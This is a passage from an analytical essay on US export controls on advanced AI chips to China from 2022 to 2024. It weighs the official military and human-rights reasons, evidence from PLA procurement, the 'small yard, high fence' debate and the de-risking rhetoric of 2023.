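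The Russian case also depended on China's compliance. Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* observed that Beijing had complied with far-reaching American restrictions on supplying Russia, partly because Chinese industry still relied on American technology. If the new policy pushed China to end that reliance, the United States would have less power to enforce future sanctions on third countries.

### Leverage, self-reliance and cost

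Rhodium described how some policymakers hoped to avoid this loss of leverage. If China could not make advanced chips but could still buy many American ones, it would remain dependent, and Washington could threaten to cut it off later. The plan required restraint, because each new blacklisting would remove a large customer and give the rest a reason to seek other suppliers. A frozen limit also undermines the plan, because it leaves the United States with less to withhold each year.

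Critics also warned that the restrictions would help Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, by one estimate that Allen cited, and programmers there relied on its CUDA software. Chinese designers needed customers to compete but could not win them without better chips. A ban on Nvidia's best products would give them those customers. Allen agreed that this was a valid objection to the early September chip restrictions on their own. He thought the October rules solved the problem by also denying Chinese designers the software, factories and machines they would need to serve those customers.

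Sullivan later gave a more general reply in an October 2024 interview with WIRED, which Slashdot excerpted, saying of China's drive for self-sufficiency, "That was the world we walked into." China had put nearly $100 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Klumpp and Hensing also find the self-reliance objection the least convincing of the common criticisms, because China's strategy had gathered momentum well before 2022 and continued access to foreign technology would have helped it.

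But this reply is more convincing about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. Beijing wanted domestic chips all along, while its internet companies mostly preferred Nvidia's. Klumpp and Hensing acknowledge that the controls could make commercial demand for domestic suppliers much more urgent. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers better customers but worse tools. The low output of Huawei's chips suggests that the worse tools mattered more, at least through 2025.

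The controls could also shrink the lead by hurting the companies that created it. Reinsch complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American exporters, whose foreign sales help pay for research. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in Fortune (2022), expected innovation to slow in both countries. Rhodium estimated that the October rules, if applied narrowly, would cost American equipment makers $1.4 billion to $3 billion a year, or about 3–6% of their worldwide sales.

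Klumpp and Hensing cite a CSIS analysis which found that companies affected by the 2022 controls increased research spending by 68% in the years that followed, compared with 27% for similar companies that the controls did not affect. This is good evidence against a collapse in research, but it doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because the affected companies included the main beneficiaries of the AI boom and might have spent even more with Chinese revenue.

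### No end point

GAO's auditors found that the United States had missed its old target of a two-generation lead. No audit could show that it had met the new aim of the largest lead possible, because a stricter rule might widen any gap. The aim alone therefore gives officials no reason to stop tightening the rules. Klumpp and Hensing attribute the steady growth of the restrictions partly to this, and they note that the administration never properly defined national security or said what made a technology critical.

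Chhabra had offered some limits. Besides asking whether foreign companies would take over the sales, he said the government should concentrate on technologies that a rival could not copy overnight. These tests help decide what to control but are less useful for deciding how long, because a technology that is hard to copy may stay that way for decades.

There was also no agreed way to measure the lead. Klumpp and Hensing cite an August 2024 study of dismantled devices which suggested that Chinese chipmakers were only three years behind TSMC. The same year Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, spoke of a ten-year gap. The device study examined the best chips that Chinese factories could make but didn't establish whether they could make them reliably. Gelsinger compared Chinese chips with ones that Intel and Nvidia were still developing. Someone who wanted tighter controls could cite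 the three-year figure as evidence that China was catching up, or the ten-year figure as evidence that the policy worked.

Sullivan did not say what China could do to have the restrictions eased. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, whom Klumpp and Hensing quote, warned that this could weaken deterrence. If Beijing expects to lose access to American technology whatever it does, the threat of a cutoff gives it no reason to hold back in a crisis over Taiwan. Klumpp and Hensing defend a version of Sullivan's strategy, but they recommend that Washington explicitly leave room to adjust some restrictions if China makes credible, lasting changes to its policies.

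## October 2022: weapons, military modernization and surveillance as the official reasons

Three weeks after Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its October 7, 2022 rule and gave narrower reasons for it. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its own citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 but did not name an American lead as a purpose of the rule.

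Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, took the same position at a public event later that month. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said the controls were "purely about national security" and were not meant to destroy China's economy. Estevez had been the Pentagon's chief logistician and its second-ranking weapons buyer, and he talked about chips in terms of sensors, missile seekers and precision guidance. China could still make older chips for washing machines and car airbags. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked whether officials had weighed the foreseeable damage to China's economy, which might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez replied that this could be a consideration but national security would override it.

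### How the wording changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security restated its reasons when it extended the controls in October 2023, and again in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

| Concern | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles | AI models that improve the design and use of weapons | AI models that help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction |
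| Military operations | Planning, logistics, electronic warfare, autonomous systems | Also target recognition, unmanned combat systems, hypersonic missile guidance | Also rapid analysis of large volumes of information for battlefield use |
| Cyber operations | Signals intelligence and jamming, but not cyber attacks | Cyber attacks | Offensive cyber operations and easier development of cyberweapons |
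| Surveillance | Monitoring and tracking of citizens | Also the police campaign in Xinjiang | Face and voice recognition used against minorities and dissidents |

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated AI as one of several uses for a powerful computer. A year later it centred its case on frontier models, the most capable AI models. It now argued that the chips were dangerous because they could train such models, which could in turn improve weapons and military decisions.

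The 2024 version also widened the range of people BIS feared, since a non-expert who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon need not belong to the Chinese military or even live in China. BIS called the ability to make advanced chips a "force-multiplying technology", which is close to Sullivan's phrase. It treated China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as a military matter, because Chinese leaders wanted such an industry to help build a world-class military by 2049. BIS had already objected in 2022 to Chinese production of advanced chips, but it now added that China's industrial policy harmed the technological leadership of the United States and its allies.

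In 2022 BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing for the listed purposes, but in the later rules it wrote mostly about what AI models could do.

### Nuclear weapons and missiles

Weapons designers use computers to simulate tests that would be expensive, dangerous or politically damaging to carry out. To model a nuclear explosion, or the airflow around a missile flying at more than five times the speed of sound, they divide space into small cells and calculate how conditions in each cell change from moment to moment. A faster computer lets them use smaller cells and try more designs.

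The link to nuclear weapons has the firmest official record. The 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The US government had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed China was using in nuclear explosive activities. It had listed five others in 2019 for their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. BIS published these conclusions but not the intelligence behind them. It also cited a 2021 American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but a growing stockpile does not prove that China needs newer chips to build it.

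The performance threshold for chips fits this reason poorly. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the limit with a score of 4,992 at 16-bit precision, but it scores only about a quarter of that at the 64-bit precision that simulation mostly needs. BIS addressed simulation more directly in another part of the rule, by requiring licences for goods destined for supercomputers in China.

Listed institutions have nevertheless continued to buy computing equipment. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate intelligence company WireScreen, summarises a study of more than 3,800 purchasing records of the Chinese government and armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) from 2019 to 2025. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 linked computers, worth about $55 million. The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, which has been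 on the Entity List since 2015. The cluster could serve weapons research or more ordinary science, and the contract alone doesn't show what the university used it for.

### Planning, autonomous systems and cyber operations

AI models can help military staff translate intercepted messages, summarise reports or compare images of the same place. For drones, engineers can train a model on a large cluster to recognise targets or coordinate movements, then run it on far less hardware. In 2022, BIS offered little public evidence for these uses, but researchers have since found many Chinese tenders that describe them.

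*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which sought AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, among other fields. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) gives two later examples. In August 2025, a PLA unit asked for a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another document called for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

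Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, counts dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters reviewed the evidence but could not verify all the tenders, according to Taipei Times (2025).

BIS added cyber operations to its reasons late, but the purchasing records on them are unusually specific. WireScreen found that a military cyber unit bought A100 and A800 chips in 2023 together with security equipment from Cisco and other American companies. The combination would suit a range for practising attacks on foreign networks. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by rapidly testing guesses. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber training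 system that had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions.

These records are good evidence of what Chinese units wanted but weaker evidence of military capability, because a tender doesn't show that the supplier delivered a working system or that anyone used it in an operation. BIS's broader claims were forecasts that large models could alter the nature of warfare or help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction.

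### Surveillance and Xinjiang

Police can use AI chips to train face and voice recognition models and to search large volumes of video for a particular person. In 2023, BIS supported its human rights argument by citing the US government's October 2019 decision to add the police authority of Xinjiang, a region in western China, and 18 of its subordinate bureaus to the Entity List. The government listed them for their part in a campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

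The example is better evidence of the abuse than of the need for advanced chips. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the police had used older hardware to build the system that BIS described. Denying them newer chips might make surveillance more expensive or hold back improvements, but it would not take away the system they already had.

Officials also used this reason to give the controls a moral purpose. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". The argument also has a separate legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls that serve foreign policy, including the protection of human rights.

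### From military buyers to the whole country

The obvious response to a danger from the Chinese military and police was to stop sales to them, and the United States had tried versions of this. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the earlier efforts as scattershot. For example, Washington restricted Huawei over the evasion of sanctions on Iran and the chipmaker SMIC over its support for military modernization.

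BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of military-civil fusion had weakened export controls aimed at prohibited users and projects, because many of these controls applied only if the American supplier knew it was helping one. BIS therefore required licences for some work on advanced Chinese chipmaking even when the supplier could not tell what the chips were for. For AI chips, it required a licence for any buyer in China and generally presumed it would refuse.

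*Silicon Twist*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had already shown how difficult it was to single out military buyers. CSET researchers screened 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for 97 identifiable AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of these chips, and the researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The sample is tiny and covers only what the military chose to publish, so it cannot show how many chips the PLA had, but it is more useful for showing how the PLA bought them. Many orders went through intermediaries, and the military also bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that American restrictions on military users did not easily reach.

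CSET recommended controls based on a chip's technical features but warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate partners and endanger the American chip industry. BIS adopted the technical approach and added a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers. The combination was close to an embargo on the best chips but left trade in lesser ones open.

Relying on inspections instead would have been difficult. The United States had one export control officer in Beijing, although Estevez said that person drew on intelligence from the whole government. American officials also needed Chinese cooperation to visit a buyer and check what had happened to the goods. On the day of the chip rule, BIS announced that it could begin restricting a company if the Chinese government failed to arrange a requested visit within 60 days.

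WireScreen's records show why a list of forbidden buyers would have struggled. They contain 374 supplier companies, some with a single employee, and include firms that switched from food trading to distributing AI chips in a day. Military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. But the records also cast doubt on how well the countrywide controls worked. About 540 of them name a specific chip:

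| Nvidia chip | Records naming it, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|
| A100 | 177 |
| A800 | 70 |
| H100 | 58 |
| H800 | 17 |

WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages, so the controls evidently caused the buyers some trouble. Its headline claim that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips is harder to confirm. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not show whether controlled chips reached the military.

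### Do armed forces need advanced chips?

The most direct objection to the official reasons is that weapons mostly use old chips. One commenter on the 2022 rule made this point and added that China could probably make the newer chips it needed for AI-driven weapons, though slowly and at great cost. BIS conceded that certain Chinese weapons might not rely on the most advanced chips, but replied that hypersonic missiles did, as did the supercomputers used to design other advanced weapons. It had also argued in 2022 that one of the newest transistor designs is naturally resistant to radiation, which makes it useful in military satellites.

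Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and a company spokesperson told The Wire China that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* disputes Huang's account, citing the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, who told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this case, but some evidence supports part of it. McFaul and Bresnick found many tenders that required domestic technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, a change from the 2020 contracts that CSET studied.

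The known military purchases are also small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, enough to fill two ordinary servers, for research on infrared and electromagnetic modelling. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* puts the average contract that Nvidia's Chinese partners won from blacklisted or military-affiliated buyers at about $250,000, and not all of those deals included Nvidia products. Even the $55 million cluster cost only about 2% as much as ByteDance's Malaysian project. These figures omit secret purchases, but they suggest that directly denying chips to the military is difficult in practice. A countrywide control can make it very hard to assemble tens of thousands of chips, but a determined buyer may still be able to fill an order as small as the laboratory's.

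McFaul and Bresnick have a better answer to the objection. They argue that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models, and that the military then adopts them. Slowing the companies should therefore slow the military, even if the PLA buys no American chips. The companies relied heavily on foreign hardware. The Wire China cites Epoch AI research that found developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024.

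This argument fits the controls much better than the one about missile parts, because training a leading model takes large clusters, which countrywide limits can obstruct. But once a company has released a model, the controls cannot take it back. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. At one byte per parameter, the larger model would take up about half the memory of a single H200.

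The case for the controls therefore depends on models that Chinese companies have yet to train, and on how much a better model would improve military performance. The tenders provide little evidence about the size of that improvement. A unit that wants translation or document analysis may gain almost as much from last year's model as from the newest, while a unit planning cyber attacks may gain a great deal from the newest. Nobody can say how much advantage a year's delay would bring without comparing older and newer models on the same military task.

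### Military reasons and the aim of a maximum lead

Once officials treat general AI capability as a military asset, almost any advance by a Chinese AI company becomes a military concern. The official reasons then lead to nearly the same policy as Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead. Estevez used both arguments at the CNAS event. He said the controls concerned only national security, but also that the United States had stopped trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". When asked whether the chip limit would rise as technology advanced, he said he expected it to stay the same.

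In a comment submitted to BIS, one commenter quoted Sullivan's speech and warned that the United States would find it harder to keep its lead if it acted alone. BIS replied in 2023 that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, but it explained them by how quickly new technology could serve sensitive military activities and human rights abuses. The note in the American Journal of International Law treats the rule as a way to achieve Sullivan's goals.

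The military wording gave BIS a stronger legal basis. The 2018 Act authorises restrictions on goods that would significantly add to another country's military potential in ways that harm American security. It also requires officials to maintain American technological leadership, but it does not list slowing a rival's civilian economy as a purpose. BIS said it did not use the Act's procedure for emerging technologies, which would have required public comment first, because it urgently needed to counter China's actions. A company would have had difficulty challenging these choices in an American court because the Act exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

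The official reasons matter more under international trade law. China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and its commerce ministry accused the United States of having "overstretched the notion of national security". The main WTO agreement on goods lets governments protect their essential security interests, including by restricting goods that directly or indirectly supply a military. The United States can justify a rule against weapons development under that exception far more easily than a rule meant generally to keep it ahead in computing.

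A similar distinction mattered when American diplomats asked allies to join the controls. Estevez planned to share intelligence on Chinese military developments and human rights abuses, which he described as threats to the allies as well. The Dutch or Japanese government could accept that argument without agreeing that its companies should give up sales to preserve an American lead. But once allies suspected that preserving that lead was the real aim, they had reason to ask whether a particular machine posed any military danger.

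The two aims imply different ways for China to get the controls lifted. If the controls are meant to address military use and repression, Beijing could in principle offer inspections or change its conduct. Estevez said his review of China policy would end when the Chinese changed their behaviour. When a reporter asked what that would take, he listed threats to China's neighbours, human rights violations, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion. BIS had not given the last two as reasons for the chip controls. Estevez added that changing China's behaviour was not his job.

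## 2022 to 2024: a small yard with a high fence, and how the yard grew

Companies could not tell from the aim of a maximum lead, or from BIS's list of military dangers, how much of their trade with China would survive. Jake Sullivan gave an answer on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS issued the chip rule, in a speech introducing the National Security Strategy. "We are now implementing it," he said of "small yard, high fence", a phrase think tanks had repeated for years that means controlling few technologies but strictly (White House, 2022).

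### Where the phrase came from

Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of CSIS had applied the phrase "small yard, high fence" to China in a 2018 Foreign Affairs article, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. They credited it to Robert Gates, who had served as defence secretary under Barack Obama. The Obama administration had overhauled export controls under a similar slogan about higher fences around fewer items, because officials wanted to spend less time on harmless sales and more on dangerous ones.

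Laskai and Sacks wrote mainly about Chinese investment in American technology companies, and they opposed separating the two countries' technology industries. To decide what belonged in the yard, they proposed asking which technologies mattered most to national security and where China was furthest behind, because China was most likely to steal those. They said officials would also have to distinguish China's ordinary commercial ambitions from subsidies and forced technology transfer. They proposed vetting Chinese companies by their shareholders, governance and military contracts, which they thought could separate good actors from bad. They also warned that limiting chip companies' sales to China would damage those companies' ability to innovate.

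Sullivan applied a different test, saying that "chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside that yard" so that rivals could not use American and allied technology against American and allied security. A foundational technology is one that many others depend on, so its dangers don't come from a single kind of buyer. Laskai and Sacks could have left a sale to a harmless Chinese retailer outside the yard, but under Sullivan's test an advanced chip belongs inside it no matter who the buyer is.

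His test is narrower in one respect, because it gives no reason to control a technology that China can get elsewhere. But it selects technologies partly by how much power Washington has over their supply, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Congress had also used "foundational" in the 2018 Act without naming any technologies, so the term did little to limit which technologies could be controlled.

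The small-yard metaphor was also hard to reconcile with Sullivan's call for as large a lead as possible. Geoffrey Gertz, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, described the conflict in *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), a New York Times essay. He wrote that the administration wanted to change the technology contest with China fundamentally without upsetting the world economy. The first aim favours a larger yard than the second does.

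### What the government added

The government widened the controls in three large steps. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Dartmouth political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno describe the 2023 and 2024 steps and compare the current controls with those of CoCom, the Cold War committee.

| Date | Main additions | What prompted them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chips redesigned to fall under the 2022 limit; 43 more countries; dozens of chipmaking technologies and materials | Sales of the A800 and H800; unusual chip trade through third countries; Chinese subsidiaries abroad |
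| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory; 24 types of chipmaking equipment; software tools; more foreign-made goods | Chinese production of advanced chips with uncontrolled tools; large Chinese purchases of memory |
| January 2025 | Licensing for AI chips in most of the world | Smuggling, and a wider plan for where the most powerful AI should be built |

The 43 countries mattered because a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary or a dealer abroad. Emily Benson, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, noted that some of these countries had suddenly begun trading far more chips. In the same update, BIS cut the de minimis allowance for advanced lithography machines to zero, so any American content, however small, could now bring a foreign machine under US rules.

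High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the earlier rules had concentrated on processors, so Chinese companies could still buy this memory in huge volumes. This was a serious omission because an AI chip is of little use without such memory. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more chips and tools made outside the United States.

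The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the largest geographical expansion of the controls. The official statement, which ArnoldIT's *National Security* (2025) reproduces, described it partly as a way to thwart smuggling. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies such as Japan faced the fewest restrictions, and China, Russia and other embargoed countries faced the most. Most of the world fell in between, including many countries that had never needed licences for these chips. A guest on a Lawfare podcast called this a step change from the small yard, under which officials had thought carefully about which countries to control.

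The expansion had a parallel in the Cold War, when controls meant to keep goods from an adversary also led the government to supervise trade with friendly countries. *The New Economic Security State*, a 2023 essay by Farrell and Newman, cites historians who say that 40% of American exports needed government approval by the mid-1980s. Officials granted 90% of the licences for trade with other "free countries".

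The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide system of chip controls, and never enforced it. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the rule in November 2026, it also imposed new licence requirements on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

### Why the boundaries kept moving

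A company facing export controls can redesign its product, substitute something the rules don't cover, or ship the goods by another route. Each response gives officials a reason to expand the controls.

Mastanduno gave a Cold War example of substitution in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview. The United States and its allies agreed to keep supercomputers from the Soviet Union. But Soviet engineers might have linked personal computers to get nearly the same capacity, so there was a case for controlling those too. The allies objected that anyone could buy a personal computer on a street corner.

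A limit on individual AI chips has the same weakness. The cluster of 36,000 H200s described earlier has a combined TPP of about 570 million. A buyer could match that with roughly 119,000 chips that each score just under the limit of 4,800, or about 237,000 if BIS halved the limit. Each reduction makes the cluster more expensive, but it also brings cheaper and more ordinary chips under control. At any limit above zero, a buyer could still build the cluster in principle.

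Officials can also respond by controlling earlier stages of the supply chain. The Bucy Report, an influential Pentagon study of 1976, argued that the United States should control the knowledge needed to design and make products, more than the products themselves. The Defense Department then drew up a list covering fifteen broad areas of technology. The reasoning had merit, since a factory is worth more to a rival than a single machine, but knowledge is harder than products to sort into military and civilian kinds. The report even favoured controlling computers in commercial use, on the grounds that they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

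Controls spread to more places when buyers reroute purchases to avoid them. A CSIS study that Lind and Mastanduno cite reports officials' view that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose one. Allen contrasted the constant search for loopholes with a government that had shown "the ability to do one update per year". With updates that infrequent, regulators have good reason to make each one broad enough to cover the evasions they expect before the next.

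Besides evasion, there was pressure from within the US government to enlarge the yard. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily battle with the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies to limit its size. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, recalled in *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that the White House wanted restrictions on more items than the Commerce Department did. Members of Congress accused the administration of weakness. A crisis could also lead to restrictions on companies for reasons unrelated to AI. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List.

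Because officials had frozen the main limits, the yard could also grow without a new rule.

### A narrow technology with a wide supply chain

Biden officials denied that the yard had grown much. Thea Kendler, the assistant commerce secretary, called the controls "calibrated and targeted". The best argument for this view is that protecting one narrow capability can require controlling many inputs. If the capability is large-scale AI computing, the processor, its memory and the machines that make both are all parts of a single target. On this view, the December 2024 additions closed gaps in the fence.

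The argument works well for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. It is less convincing for some of BIS's original controls. The October 2022 rule restricted tools for Chinese factories making flash memory, the ordinary storage in phones and laptops, with 128 or more layers. It also restricted tools for making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5. The controls were therefore already broad in some areas when Sullivan described the yard as small that same week.

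The consultant Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026) that the yard now covers entire supply chains. He blames the government for failing to define "advanced" or to update the definition as the industry progressed. He also says that no one weighed costs against benefits before the 2022 controls, and that the controls led Beijing to restrict exports of rare earths, which American missile makers need.

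Triolo overstates the breadth of the controls in places. He includes wind turbines and pharmaceuticals because officials called clean energy and biotechnology national security concerns, but calling an industry important is not the same as requiring licences for its products. His criticism of the chip limits is stronger, although officials deliberately kept those limits fixed, even as they became outdated, so that the American lead would grow. The underlying disagreement is about whether the United States should want the widest possible lead.

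Triolo wants to lift the memory controls entirely, partly because Chinese memory factories that can't buy American tools have become test sites for Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers can then apply what they learn to processors. He takes this as proof that the controls backfired. But a supporter of the controls could argue that if experience with memory carries over to processors so readily, BIS was right to treat the two as one problem. Settling the dispute would require knowing how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have improved if American competitors had kept selling in China.

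### Was the yard too big or the fence too low?

Lind and Mastanduno think a growing yard eventually weakens the fence. A longer control list means more licences to review, more companies with a reason to cheat and more allies who doubt the purpose. They judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow embargo. By the 1970s the members were requesting thousands of exceptions a year. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. The machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

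This history supports their warning about allies better than their claim about size. The exceptions multiplied during détente, when governments on both sides wanted more trade, and might have multiplied even with a short list. Toshiba changed its mind more because of French cheating than because of the number of controlled goods. The current controls provide more direct evidence. Japan resisted when Washington tried to extend them to chemicals, a major Japanese export. The broader controls also led the United States to give TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their own factories in China, because a strict rule would have hurt allied companies.

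Mastanduno still thinks export controls are worth having if officials keep the list short and expect only a modest benefit.

A 2026 reply to Triolo, published by the Asia Society, takes nearly the opposite view and blames the trouble on a fence that is too low. American enforcement relies on paper declarations and the honesty of middlemen. According to the reply, a $2.5 billion smuggling case involving servers from the American company Supermicro showed that people could defeat this system by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. The reply recommends technology that confirms where an exported chip is. If officials knew that chips sold to Singapore had stayed there, they would have less need to restrict those sales.

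Location checks would be a real improvement, but only against rerouting. They can't stop a manufacturer from designing a chip just below the limit, and they wouldn't flag a chip that a Chinese company rents in an approved data centre abroad.

Stricter controls on chipmaking tools (a higher fence) may require blocking more sales (a bigger yard). Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* describes a type of ASML lithography machine that can make both ordinary 28-nanometre chips and controlled 7-nanometre ones. The Dutch government let some Chinese companies buy one model for older chips, and the buyers stockpiled the machines or moved them to advanced production lines. The foundation says that Huawei's AI chips all depend on such equipment. Foreign officials have little control over what a machine makes once it is in China, so the surest remedy is to refuse it to every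 Chinese factory, including those that make chips for cars and washing machines.

Some supporters of strict controls objected to expanding them gradually. In ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo*, the hosts compared the December 2024 additions to taking away the pieces of a puzzle one at a time, which lets China concentrate on replacing each missing piece while it still has the others. If they are right, the government should have controlled more in 2022 and less afterwards. Starting narrowly and adding controls each year gave Chinese companies a warning and time to prepare. But Washington would have had even more trouble getting Japan and the Netherlands to accept broad controls at the outset.

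### What officials would need to know

In the 2023 essay, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman doubted that the government could carry out the small-yard idea properly. They argued that keeping the yard small requires precise controls, and therefore a detailed understanding of each industry and of where innovation is heading. They found that American officials had little of this knowledge. Officials relied on incomplete commercial databases and on companies that disclosed information reluctantly and often did not know their own suppliers' suppliers. Farrell and Newman warned that agencies with strong powers but little knowledge would tend to overuse those powers, and they wanted the government to build expertise before relying further on restrictions.

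In a separate article before the 2024 election, Farrell and Newman conceded that the approach might counter China at a modest economic cost if the yard stayed small. They thought the outcome would be unpredictable if Donald Trump won. Keeping the yard small is difficult because the phrase "small yard, high fence" includes no criteria for which technologies to leave out and no guidance on how to resist requests to add more.

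Nvidia's H20 shows how hard it was to make the forecasts that the controls required. Officials had designed the limits mainly to obstruct the training of leading models. They revised them in October 2023, and Nvidia made the H20 to comply. Triolo recounts that running finished models then became a larger part of AI work, and that the H20 turned out to be very good at it. By April 2025 the government was requiring licences for the chip, which had been legal to sell for the previous eighteen months.

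## 2023 to 2024: de-risking or containment

As the controls spread, American officials had to answer the charge that they were using military danger as a pretext for holding back China's economy. China's leader, Xi Jinping, made the charge in March 2023, when he told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "comprehensive containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. This was a rare explicit comment, according to NHPR's *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict* (2023). Containment, the American strategy toward the Soviet Union during the Cold War, means limiting a rival's overall power or growth rather than only particular threats from it.

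American and European officials replied that they wanted "de-risking", meaning that they would reduce specific dangerous dependencies or technology transfers without ending economic ties.

### Three speeches in the spring of 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, set out the idea of de-risking in Brussels on March 30. She argued in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* (2023) that cutting Europe off from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest. China took 9% of the European Union's goods exports and supplied more than 20% of its goods imports, and she thought most of this trade carried no particular risk.

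Von der Leyen warned that Europe relied on China for 98% of its rare earths and 97% of its lithium, which gave Beijing leverage. She also warned that European companies' money and expertise could strengthen the armed forces and intelligence services of "systemic rivals". She proposed making European industry more competitive, using existing trade powers faster, creating new ones for sensitive fields such as chips and AI, and working with partner countries.

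Chip export controls address only the danger of selling chips to China. They do not reduce Western dependence on Chinese minerals, and may prompt China to exploit that dependence. "De-risking" therefore covers some policies that barely affect China, such as opening a lithium mine in Europe, and others that deliberately deprive it of something it wants, such as advanced chips.

In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, delivered at Johns Hopkins University on April 20, Yellen said the government did not design its security measures to gain a competitive economic advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She acknowledged that the measures might have economic effects, and said the government would put security first even if that hurt American economic interests. She called a full separation of the two economies "disastrous for both countries".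 She also promised measures that were narrow, enforceable and "readily adaptable when circumstances change", but did not say which changes would lead the government to adapt them.

Her denial of a commercial motive is fairly convincing, because the controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best products in a country where it dominated the market. Her denial that they were meant to stifle China's technological modernization is harder to accept, because advanced chips and AI are central to China's plans for it.

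A week later Sullivan rejected Beijing's description of the controls as a "technology blockade". In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he called them "tailored measures" that covered a narrow slice of technology and were aimed at a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He said they would stay focused on technology that could "tilt the military balance". He did not repeat the call he had made seven months earlier for the largest possible lead.

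Sullivan also noted that US-China trade had reached a record in 2022, which is good evidence that Washington was not ending trade in general. But total trade was so large, more than $700 billion in 2021 by Yellen's figure, that it could keep rising even if the United States cut off one Chinese industry completely.

### Sullivan's restatements in 2024

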